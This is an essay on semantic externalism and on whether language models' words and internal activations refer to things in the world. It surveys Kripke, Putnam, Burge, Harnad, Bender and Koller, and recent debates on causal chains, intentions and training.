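# Semantic externalism and whether language models' representations are about the world

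## What semantic externalism says and how a language model learns its words

Semantic externalism is the view that what a word or thought refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history and the community that uses it. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s with human speakers in mind. It is now also relevant to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text by predicting text. Suppose a model outputs the sentence "Peano was a mathematician". Giuseppe Peano was an Italian who died in 1932, and the model's only link to him is text, including a great many sentences that contain his name. Is any part of the sentence, or of the model that produced it, about Peano himself?

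Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing it picks out. Aboutness, which philosophers also call intentionality, is the wider property of being directed at something, as a belief about Paris is. In the Peano case, at least three things could have this property: the word "Peano" in the output, the model as a speaker (which may or may not refer to Peano by producing the word), and the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes along the way. Even among people, what a word refers to can differ from what the speaker refers to. A soprano who has learned an Italian aria by sound alone may sing a word that refers to Rome without referring to anything herself. A lecturer who has the logician Kurt Gödel in mind but says "Peano" by mistake is talking about Gödel with a word that refers to Peano.

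In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask only about a model's words. They imagine that ants crossing some sand happen to leave a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke has made a false claim about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved incompleteness. The ants have said nothing, and any meaning an onlooker finds in the pattern comes from the onlooker. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like the ants' trail or Luke's message.

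### Reference without knowledge

A natural explanation of the difference is that Luke knows who Peano is. For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers held something close to this: a speaker's beliefs fix what a name refers to. In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from January 1970, Saul Kripke set out a developed version of this view as a list of theses to attack. The first step is to collect every property the speaker believes the name's bearer to have. According to the theory, the speaker believes that some of these properties, singly or together, pick out one individual. The name refers to the one object that has most of the properties, perhaps with the important ones given more weight. If no single object meets this condition, the name refers to nothing. The speaker can also know without any investigation that the bearer, if there is one, has most of the properties, and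 on a stronger version this is a necessary truth. Kripke accepted the first step as a mere definition but thought the other theses were false.

One of his examples is Jonah. Biblical scholars, he reports, generally hold that Jonah was a real prophet but that the great fish and the journey to Nineveh are legend. Their position makes sense, whether or not it is true. If the vote decided whom a name refers to, it would not make sense, because nobody would win the vote and "Jonah" would name no one.

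Mandelkern and Linzen's similar case of Luke is more damaging to the older view, because Luke's information about Peano picks out the wrong man. Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article whose only sentence was the false one that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic in 1931. That is all the information he has about Peano, and it fits Gödel. On the older view, "Peano" in Luke's message therefore refers to Gödel, and the message is true. But almost anyone who hears the story judges that the message is about Peano and is false.

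Luke has at least one correct belief about Peano, that he is the man people call "Peano". The older view can't use this belief to explain whom Luke refers to, because Kripke requires that a theory of reference not be circular. The explanation would rely on the relation of calling someone by a name, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. It also doesn't help if Luke guesses that Peano's contemporaries used the name. Mandelkern and Linzen, adapting another point of Kripke's, imagine that Peano and Gödel were both called "Georg Kreisel" in life and got their present names later. Luke's guess would then be false, but he would still be talking about Peano.

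Externalists hold that a causal-historical chain connects Luke to Peano. This chain is the sequence of uses that links a present use of a word to the thing first named. Somebody introduced the name for Peano, others picked it up from them, and it eventually reached the writer of the bad article and then Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen call a single first naming an idealization, since the real origins of words are often diffuse. For Luke's use of the name to refer to Peano, its history only has to lead back to Peano and not to Gödel. Luke does not have to know that history, and he is in fact wrong about where it leads.

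### Twin Earth, elms and arthritis

Hilary Putnam made a similar case about words for kinds of stuff. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a different and very complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. The inhabitants speak what sounds like English and call this liquid "water". Suppose that in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a speaker on Earth had an exact double on Twin Earth (ignoring the water in human bodies). The two had the same experiences, dispositions and inner speech. Yet the word "water" referred to H₂O when the Earth speaker used it and to XYZ when the double did. A later visitor from Earth who had learned the chemistry could correctly report that Twin Earth has no water.

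Mandelkern and Linzen think the chemists who found water's formula discovered what water was and did not give the word a new meaning. They therefore think it is wrong to say that the word covered both liquids in 1750 and that its meaning narrowed when the formula was found. On Putnam's account, someone in 1750 who pointed at a lake and said "this is water" already meant whatever is the same liquid as that, and left it to later science to find out what makes something the same liquid.

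No one in 1750 could have told the two liquids apart, so in that example the speakers' physical surroundings determine what their word refers to. In another of Putnam's examples, what a word refers to depends on other people. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and his idea of each was the same. But if he had pointed at an elm and said "this is a beech", he would have been wrong, which means that his word "beech" still referred to beeches. This is partly because of the word's history, as before, and partly because of deference, which is using a word to mean whatever one's community or its experts mean by it. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, whereas philosophers had tended to think of all words as being like a hammer, which one person can use alone.

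Twin Earth also gives a way to divide content into two kinds. A state's content is how it presents things as being, which can be true or false. Wide content depends on a system's environment or history as well as its internal states. Narrow content depends only on internal states, so internal duplicates must share it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*, the debate over externalism is about whether beliefs, desires and intentions have wide or narrow content. The speaker on Earth and the double both assent to "water is wet", but their beliefs differ in wide content because one concerns H₂O and the other XYZ. If they also share a narrow content, it might be something like the thought that the clear drinkable liquid around here is wet. Philosophers dispute whether narrow content exists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow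 Mental Content* records, and those who defend it disagree about what sort of content it would be.

Putnam's cases are mainly about words. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the argument to beliefs, using an example that doesn't require a second planet. The example has three steps. First, a patient has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than liver cancer. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints. The patient gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong.

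Second, we imagine the patient living through exactly the same physical events from birth, with the same aches and the same words heard and spoken, but in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Third, the word does not mean arthritis in that community, and he has no other word that does, so he cannot believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may well be true. His body and its whole history are the same in both situations, and only the people around him differ.

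An opponent can resist the third step by holding that the patient attached a looser, private meaning to "arthritis" all along, and so had the same belief in both communities. But someone with a private meaning could have replied to the doctor that this was what he called arthritis. The patient instead accepts the correction, and so treats the doctor's standard as applying to his own use of the word. If Burge is right, a complete physical description of a thinker can leave open what the thinker believes. This conclusion is stronger than one about the meaning of sentences, and it matters more for the inside of a language model.

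### The grounding problem

All these people have had plenty of contact with the world. Luke has met human beings, and the patient has aching joints. A system that has only ever received symbols seems worse placed. The grounding problem is the question of how symbols or vectors in a machine could be about things without an interpreter supplying the meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, which defines each unknown string of characters with more unknown strings. He thought someone learning Chinese as a second language might manage it, with difficulty, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on a first language and on experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for a learner with no first language, and that this learner's position was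 closer to that of a machine that only manipulates symbols.

Harnad argues that the symbols in a book get their meaning from the people who write and read it. Readers can also successfully interpret the symbols that a computer program manipulates, but that interpretation is, in his word, "parasitic" on the readers. To have meaning of its own, the system would need to connect its symbols to things without relying on an interpreter. Harnad proposed doing this by building symbols up from sensory input. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems in his strict sense, and even suggested that they could make the connection. Present language models are neural networks, so if his argument applies to them, it is because of their input and not simply because they are machines. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) makes the comparison on the grounds that a network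 trained only on text can master the relations among symbols but, it seems, never get from any of them to the things they stand for.

Bender and Koller (2020) argued for the same conclusion in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. This works for small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say similar things. But when a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs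 for help making a weapon, the octopus can't offer any useful advice.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke, where an intent is about something outside language. They claim that a learner exposed only to expressions has too little information to recover the intents. If A finds the octopus's replies meaningful, that is because A does all the interpreting.

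The octopus story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction that a system trained only on the form of language will fail a sufficiently sensitive test of conversation. Millière and Buckner note that leading models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell machine from human. These models have usually learned from more than raw text, so their success doesn't quite settle what the octopus could do, but few people would now base the argument on the bear example.

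The claim about meaning does not depend on the forecast. Part of the evidence for that claim is that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. Putnam could not pick out an elm from a row of beeches either, yet his word "elm" referred to elms, so failing such a test does not show that a word lacks a referent. The two cases still differ greatly, because Putnam could recognize trees and ask a forester, whereas the octopus could not recognize the referent of any of its words for things on the islands. Mandelkern and Linzen also point out that Bender and Koller ask what a system can *learn* about meaning, which is a separate question from what its words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that the text a model trains on has a history leading back to things, and that the model's words may inherit their reference through that history.

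### What goes into a model

A language model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple units joined by connections that each carry a numerical weight. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of them. In OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, "metaphysics" becomes "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" can come to carry information about the class. An activation is the vector of numbers a network computes at a particular layer while processing a piece of text. When philosophers ask whether a model's internal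 states are about anything, they mostly mean its activations.

Training starts from random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over text, often trillions of words of it. At each position the network computes a probability for every possible next token given the tokens so far, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the token that came next would have got a higher probability. After many repetitions the network will give "mathematician" a high probability after "Peano was a". This procedure always compares the prediction with what somebody wrote, not with Peano himself.

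The objective used to train a network doesn't fully describe what the network learned to do. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from a network's training on token prediction that predicting tokens is all it does. A network might predict text about chess partly by keeping track of the board. Researchers would have to examine the trained network to find out whether it does.

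Pretraining yields a system that continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples of good replies to requests and usually on feedback from people. In a common form of feedback training, which Millière and Buckner describe in the 2024 paper, workers rank several of the model's replies by how helpful, harmless and honest they are. Developers train a second model to predict such rankings, then adjust the first model's weights to favour replies that the second scores highly. This stage is especially relevant to the question of aboutness because facts about the world now affect the weights through people's judgements of the model's own output. For example, a worker who marks down a false answer about Peano does so because of the facts about Peano. After training, the weights stay fixed, and conversations with users do not change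 them.

Researchers have two main tools for examining the result. A probe is a small separate model trained to read a property off activations. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with grammatical number. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are", which agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer, singular "cabinet". Researchers collect activations from many sentences, train a probe to classify the subject as singular or plural, and test it on sentences it has not seen. A high score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation or weight to see what changes downstream. In 2022, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about number from a model's activations, and its verb agreement got worse, which is good evidence that the model had been using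 that information.

Researchers can use the same tools to look for traces of facts about language, such as grammatical number, and of facts about cities or dates. But to say that an activation is *about* a city, and could be wrong about it, we need a theory of content as well as a probe. One example is teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state represents what it was selected to carry information about or respond to.

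Many current models accept images and use tools such as web search, which gives them a causal route to some things that does not pass through anyone's description. The text-only model is still the hard case because it has the least to work with. If its words can refer, sensors are not necessary for reference. Images also help less than they seem to. Nobody learns what "1931" or "incompleteness" refers to from a photograph, and an image reaches the network as numbers, just as text does. Even Harnad, who wanted to ground symbols in sensory input, said that an internal copy of a sensory pattern no more means its object than the image in a camera does.

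### Five positions on whether models have semantics

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the literature by the kind of meaning each author grants to models and by where that meaning is supposed to come from. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, as when "she bought a car" implies "she bought a vehicle". Referential semantics concerns relations between words and the world. His distinctions allow sixteen combinations, of which he finds five with defenders:

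1. John Searle and, later, Bender and Koller hold that models have syntax and no semantics, because training that concerns only the arrangement of forms cannot produce meaning.
2. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill grant models inferential semantics but not referential semantics, and add that many meaningful terms have no clear referent anyway.
3. Ellie Pavlick, and Søgaard in earlier work, hold that models can have referential semantics too, because relations among their internal states mirror relations among things outside.
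4. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, and on Søgaard's reading Mandelkern and Linzen, base reference on a model's place in a chain of communication, whatever its internal states are like.
5. Patrick Butlin, and Dimitri Coelho Mollo with Raphaël Millière, allow referential semantics only to chatbots, whose training includes feedback from people.

Søgaard defends a sixth position, that both internal structure and outside history give models reference. Colour words depend more on structure, and proper names more on history. His main objection to the fifth position is that fine-tuning might happen to leave a model's weights unchanged, and then one of two identical files would understand language while the other would not. A convinced externalist need not find this absurd, since Burge's patient is also internally the same in both of his communities. In his positive case for structure, Søgaard claims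 empirical support only for what he calls weak referential semantics, a link from a model's states to some other representation of the world, such as the vectors of an image model.

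## Thought experiments on whether a model's words inherit their reference

Mandelkern and Linzen build their case on the contrast between Luke's message and the ants' trail. The argument has three steps:

1. Luke's message is about Peano and the ants' trail is not. The reason cannot be knowledge or experience of Peano, which Luke lacks. It is that Luke's use of the name has a history leading back to Peano.
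2. The people who wrote a model's training text used "Peano" with that same history behind them. The model's input is therefore more than a set of bare shapes.
3. So if the model's own use of "Peano" continues the history in the right way, its word refers to Peano, however little the model knows and whatever senses it lacks.

The answer then depends on the condition in the last step. In an early draft, Mandelkern and Linzen asked whether the model is part of a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" traces back to him. In the published article, they ask whether the right kind of causal-historical chain connects the model's use of the name to Peano, and treat membership of a speech community as the obvious way to get one. But such a chain can exist without membership, since a photocopy of Luke's message still mentions Peano even though the photocopier doesn't speak English.

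They say they have no decisive argument that the condition holds, even for the model's words alone. Their evidence is that chatbots seem to converse in ordinary ways, which makes them more like Luke than the ants. This won't persuade anyone who accepts Bender and Koller's octopus story, because the octopus also seemed to converse in ordinary ways.

Belonging to a speech community may also require drawing the inferences other members draw, for example from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen answer that a model trained on text is well placed to learn such connections between words. They leave open a different objection, that passing on a name requires an intention.

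In Mandelkern and Linzen's last thought experiment, Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and turns his brainwaves into messages. Over time he learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". They expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano.

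A case like this can refute the claim that reference is impossible without sensory contact with the world. One clear exception is enough, and it can be imaginary because the claim is about what is possible. But neither Luke nor Izzy shows what is sufficient for reference, because both have a great deal that a model may lack. Izzy, for example, is a human being who wants to get out. Someone who thinks reference requires a mind with wishes and intentions can agree that Izzy refers to Peano and still deny that a model's words refer. To test that view, we would need a case that keeps the history of the words but removes the mind. Many people think a language model is such a case, but they disagree about whether its words refer.

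### Training as a link in the chain

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), argues that the condition does hold, at least for some words. He makes his task harder by assuming that present models have no mental states. Within Kripke's theory, he distinguishes fixing a name's reference, by pointing or by giving a description, from transmitting it to later speakers. A model cannot point at anything, but people fixed the reference of "Barack Obama" long before any model used the name, so the model only has to receive it.

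A speaker does not inherit a word's reference just by starting to use the word. In Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person's use of the name refers to the aardvark, not to Napoleon. Koch concludes that something must secure continuity between earlier uses of a name and a newcomer's later ones. An intention to use the name as others do can secure it in people, and Koch thinks training secures it in a model.

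Koch's proposed mechanism is ordinary pretraining. A model that drifted towards using "Napoleon" for aardvarks would predict the text worse, and further training would correct it. Koch describes such systems as built to use words just as they are used in the training texts. This rules out the aardvark case, and he thinks Kripke's requirement was meant only to do that. He adds that this is a contingent fact about present models, since someone could train a system to depart from human usage.

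Matching a pattern of use does not by itself fix what a word refers to, because people on Earth and Twin Earth used "water" in the same pattern for different liquids. Koch can accept this because, on his account, the human authors supply the reference and training only keeps the model's use tied to theirs. A sceptic will reply that copying a practice, however accurately, is different from taking part in it. Koch's answer depends on his reading that Kripke required an intention only as a safeguard against deviation, so that another safeguard could replace it.

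Koch claims this only for proper names and for what he calls, following the philosopher Christian Nimtz, paradigm terms. A paradigm term applies to whatever stands in a certain relation to sample cases in the actual world. "Is water", for example, applies to whatever is the same liquid as the liquid in a given sample. Paradigm terms include "gold", "tiger" and "electron", as well as social terms such as "money" and "point guard". Koch limits his claim to names and paradigm terms because these are the words for which Kripke's two-part story works. People can introduce them with samples and pass them on without being able to define them. He leaves open whether other words in a model's output refer.

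### Water and oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag argues against what he calls naive externalism, the idea that a word's history is enough to give it a referent. He grants that Mandelkern and Linzen never quite endorse this idea, but he thinks it is what makes reference seem so easy to establish in their argument.

His argument uses a theory of explanation on which "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?". A good answer must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Suppose John has paresis, a disease that occurs only in people with untreated syphilis. We can explain why he has it when José and Maryan do not by saying that he had untreated syphilis and they didn't. This explanation is far from complete, since only about one in ten people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, but it identifies a difference between John and the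 other two.

An externalist can say that "water", as people on Earth use it, refers to H₂O and not to XYZ because H₂O is in the word's history on Earth and XYZ is not. But that history doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to *oxygen*. Every H₂O molecule contains an oxygen atom, so whenever anyone used the word in the presence of water, oxygen was there too.

Ostertag tries several repairs on the externalist's behalf. One is that the word traces back to H₂O, perhaps to an event at which somebody named it. But any such event also involved oxygen, so it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O instead. Deference to the whole community doesn't help either, because the community can't defer to itself.

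Deference to chemists looks more promising but has the same problem. Perhaps ordinary speakers use "water" for whatever chemists use it for, and chemists tend to use it when H₂O is present, but oxygen is also present on all those occasions. The externalist could reply that chemists use "water" only in the presence of *pure* H₂O and have no such habit with pure oxygen. This would separate the two substances, but it is false, because chemists also ask for a glass of water without expecting a pure sample.

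The last repair counts only what chemists say in scientific communication. Ostertag objects that ordinary speakers would then have to defer to exactly the right subset of chemists' remarks, and it is hard to see how they could if, as the naive externalist holds, their beliefs and abilities play no part. Ostertag also objects that the repair assumes chemists at work use the word in only one way, and quotes the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who points out that a chemist who wants more warm water for a bath will accept the normal mix of isotopes, but means something stricter when making the same request during an isotope-sensitive experiment.

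An externalist might instead reject the theory of explanation. If "Why does 'water' refer to H₂O?" is a complete question, then "because the word traces back to H₂O" may be a complete answer, even if it doesn't address the further question about oxygen. Ostertag replies that this answer no longer looks like an explanation once everyone knows that the word also traces back to oxygen. That reply seems right even for someone with no view about whether explanations must be contrastive.

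The problem applies equally to human speakers, and Ostertag poses the question about them. If history alone cannot settle what "water" refers to, it cannot do so for Luke or for a chemist. A closely related difficulty is the qua problem, which arises because any sample that people point at when they introduce a word belongs to many kinds at once. Human uses of "water" do refer to water, so something besides history must select it. On Putnam's account, the people who pointed at lakes meant whatever was *the same liquid* as the stuff in front of them. Oxygen atoms bound up in a lake are not a liquid, so they do not qualify. Koch's analysis of "is water" includes the same relation. The relation leaves some vagueness about isotopes, as Weisberg's chemists show, but it rules out oxygen.

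This solution relies on something in the minds of the people who introduced the word, so it does refute naive externalism. But it doesn't show that a model must have the same thing in mind. A child who learns "water" doesn't have to work out why the word excludes oxygen, because earlier speakers have already settled that. If Koch is right that models only receive reference, the same could be true of them. Ostertag's own conclusion allows for this. He accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models can have the intentions that Kripke required, or if reference doesn't depend on deferring to other people's usage, though he doubts that either condition holds. The oxygen problem therefore doesn't settle whether a model's words refer.

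### Words that no chain explains

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024), object to externalism for people as well as machines. As internalists, they hold that meaning depends on structures in the speaker's mind. They agree that whether a model's words refer matters in practice. If a model writes a biography of Peano and the name in it refers to nobody, we seem unable to call the true parts true and the false parts false.

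Their first complaint is that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss names and words for natural kinds as if the rest of language worked the same way. It is hard to say what "democracy", "love" or "mathematics" could trace back to, other than people's concepts. The words "I", "here" and "now" are harder still, because what they pick out depends on who is speaking, where and when. It is unclear where a language model is, and so what place "here" could refer to in its output.

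This is a fair limit on what Mandelkern and Linzen have shown, and Koch states a similar one himself. It is weaker as an objection to externalism about names, because no externalist thinks that "I" gets its referent through a chain of uses going back to a first naming. "I" refers, roughly, to whoever is using it, and the difficulty is how to apply that rule to a system that may run in several data centres at once.

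Baggio and Murphy also deny that words refer at all, and hold instead that people refer by using words. They argue that Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader's language faculty the same sort of data, but that the reader suspects Luke of meaning something. The reader can only suspect this, because a virus on the phone could have produced the message. But this example shows only that a reader may be unable to tell whether somebody meant something. Whether somebody did is a further fact, and externalists hold that reference can depend on facts hidden from everyone in the conversation.

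Baggio and Murphy then imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences, and suppose it becomes as fluent and accurate as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think it obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would follow. An externalist can agree that the ant-trail model's words would not refer, since no use of "Peano" in its training would lead back to Peano. The example is instead a problem for anyone who thinks fluency is enough for reference. Externalists would have to treat the two models differently even if their weights were the same, as with Søgaard's two identical files.

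Baggio and Murphy suggest replacing reference with aboutness. Neither a model nor its words would refer to electrons, but its summary of physics papers would be *about* electrons, in that it has the subject matter it would have had if a person had written it. We could then call the summary true or false. But the ants' trail would also have been about Peano if a person had written it, so the test does not distinguish the trail from the summary. To distinguish them, Baggio and Murphy would have to appeal to how the summary came to exist. They could start with the internal states they mention, which explain how well models sort texts by topic.

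### Externalism without the human conditions

Philosophers developed theories of reference with human speakers in mind, and several have asked which parts of these theories a machine must satisfy. Butlin (2021), in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, distinguishes two kinds of system that interact with the world only through text. Butlin argues that a bare language model cannot represent the objects that language describes, because it performs only linguistic tasks. A chatbot may perform tasks that concern those objects, in which case it can share our concepts through language, much as Burge's patient shares his doctor's concept of arthritis.

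Butlin wrote when GPT-3 was the leading example of a language model. Today's chatbots are mostly language models with further training, often for practical tasks such as writing and running code, so his reasoning favours most of the systems people use. Butlin's question is also more demanding than Mandelkern and Linzen's. He asks whether a system could have concepts and understand language, whereas Luke's word for Peano would refer to Peano even if Luke had no task that concerned Peano.

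Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, go further and propose revising existing externalist theories, which they say suffer from "crippling anthropocentric biases". Their remedy, anthropocentric abstraction, keeps the general structure of a theory and drops the features that belong only to human beings. Their main example is an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, that classifies a loan applicant called Lucie as high risk. Kripke's account of reference requires a naming ceremony and an intention to preserve reference, and SmartCredit has neither. Cappelen and Dever replace these with training. People labelled past cases as high or low risk, and the training algorithm scored the network by how well its outputs matched the labels. On their account, this process anchors the output to the property of being high risk, so the output means *high risk*.

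If the person doing the labelling got three people wrong, the output might mean *high risk* or *high risk or one of those three people*. The scoring rule could also affect what the output means. One common rule, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the network's probability and the right answer. Another, log loss, uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the network gives a truly risky applicant a 0.1 per cent chance of being risky instead of 1 per cent, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2 per cent and the log-loss penalty by half. Cappelen and Dever describe a case in which SmartCredit makes extreme errors about bitcoin speculators. Its output might then mean *high risk* if the Brier score defines the anchoring, and *bitcoin speculator or otherwise high risk* if log loss does.

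To choose between such candidates, they recommend the theory of content that would give the *interpreters* the most knowledge. Awkwardly, what SmartCredit's output means could then depend on how many bitcoin speculators live nearby and on what the bank does with its reports. Harnad wanted meaning that did not depend on interpreters, so he would hardly accept this as an example.

The example fits language models poorly, since nobody labels their pretraining text for the property of being Peano. But the method of abstraction still applies to them, and Koch uses it on a rival to Kripke's theory. Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. Suppose a youth nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village, and many years later a stranger arrives whom the villagers mistake for him. At first "Turnip" still refers to the youth, but as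 more and more of the villagers' information comes from the stranger, the name comes to refer to the stranger. Koch replaces the beliefs Evans had in mind with a model's data about which words occur near the name, and takes the referent to be the dominant source of the human authors' information. On this version, a name could change its referent in a model's output because the writing about it had changed, even if nobody decided to rename anything.

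Cappelen and Dever's other examples include a public safety system that reports "safe" to a user in Oslo and "unsafe" to one in Stockholm. Each report is about the place the system is assessing, which suggests how a machine's "here" might have a referent even if the machine has no particular location. They also imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its own categories after training. It might correct its trainers' mistakes, settle on a medically better category than cancer, or end up with categories that make no sense. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many questions about such cases, such as when the detector's reports would stop being about cancer, have no answer yet, and that the answers will depend on how speakers decide to treat these systems. If this applies to language models as well, then people who consult their intuitions about whether a model's "Peano" refers may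 be helping to decide whether it does, rather than discovering a fact about it.

### Two towns called Paris

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) accepts that a causal chain can connect a model's words to things, but objects that the chain does not explain how a model uses the connection. A model will usually continue "The Louvre is located in" and "Paris, Texas is located in" differently, and the history of the word "Paris" does not explain how it does this.

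Rhee's proposal is that reference works through a referential profile. This is the organized set of descriptions, inferences, contrasts and corrections through which people converge on one thing when they use an expression. Human profiles also draw on memory, perception and feeling. A model has none of these, but the profiles leave traces in text, and training turns the traces into numerical relations. Rhee derives part of this from the training rule. At each position the network computes an activation h and, from it, a score z for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities. If L is the error that training tries to reduce, the effect of each token's score on the error is

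∂L/∂z = p − 1 for the token that came next, and ∂L/∂z = p for every other token,

where p is the probability that the network gave to that token. Each step therefore pushes the score of the actual next token up and all the others down. Over a great many texts, contexts that mention the Louvre and contexts that mention Texas come to produce different activations, and these favour different continuations.

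When a name has only one bearer, explaining how a model produces the name doesn't change what it refers to. Kripke didn't explain how a speaker's brain produces the word "Peano", and his theory didn't require him to. But history alone doesn't settle the reference of an ambiguous name like "Paris". The training text contains one chain of use leading back to the French capital and another leading back to the town in Texas, and something about each occurrence of "Paris" in the output has to determine which chain it continues. For people, the obvious candidate is the speaker's intention.

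Mandelkern and Linzen discuss the same difficulty with the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", which could be about a fruit or a bird. They think the surrounding words or the model's internal vectors can settle which is meant. Researchers who examined BERT, an early language model, found that its vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense. In such cases, externalists must rely on facts about the context or the model's internals, as well as on history.

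Profiles could not determine reference alone, since the profile of "water" in 1750 would have been the same on Twin Earth. Rhee does not claim that they can, and describes any reference models have as derived from human dealings with the world.

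## Arguments that reference needs intentions, and the case of names a model invents

When someone mentions Paris and it is unclear which one, we ask which they meant. Kripke gave speakers' intentions a role even when a name has only one bearer. He held that someone who learns a name must intend it to refer to whatever it referred to for the person who passed it on. Someone who names a pet aardvark Napoleon has no such intention. If this intention is required and models can't have it, their words don't inherit reference, however good the history of those words is.

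Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, thinks a speaker needs the intention only when she first adds the name to her vocabulary. After that, she just needs to have no conflicting intention. The intention can also be thin. Luke only has to intend to use "Peano" as the writer of the article did. A thick intention would rest on substantive beliefs about who Peano was, and the only one Luke has is false. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any intention required for reference must be thin. They have in mind a general intention to take part in a community's language, which many speakers could not put into words. They know of no clear argument that models have such an intention or that they lack it.

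### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models do lack the intentions that meaning requires:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

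Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case for the claim that meaning needs intentions starts from ambiguity. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can all see that it is a baseball bat, so they assume she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If they are right, her intention helped to settle what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

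Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. If a model with no intentions outputs these sentences, Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no fact about what it has stated. They extend the point to all words. The same marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and by arbitrary convention "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but means footwear in Canada. On their view, a speaker's intention connects an utterance to one set of conventions, although nobody can make a word mean anything they like by intending it.

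The attitudes they require are implicit, and they don't think that speakers consciously plan any of this. Sita's implicit beliefs about meaning consist in a system of concepts that match the words she knows, with one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. Her implicit intention consists in the fact that a thought containing one of these concepts explains what she says.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit attitudes of this kind:

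- The software that cuts text into tokens aims at efficiency and ignores units of meaning. It gives "bat" the same number, and so the same vector, in both senses.
- Developers can train the same type of network on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors would tell it which kind of data they encode.
- Training teaches a model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together.
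- A model usually picks its next token partly at random, and may give inconsistent answers to one question. Sita also has a choice of words, but she chooses among words that would express the same belief.

### Replies to externalists and conceptual-role theorists

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but reject "weak deference", the idea that a word keeps its conventional meaning as long as its user acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it that way. In their version of Luke's case, the speaker defers because she acquired a concept of Peano from a web page, and this concept explains her later uses of the name. If she then called her aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept. They think a model has neither concept. They add that a general intention to join in a community's language could not determine which kind of bat Sita means.

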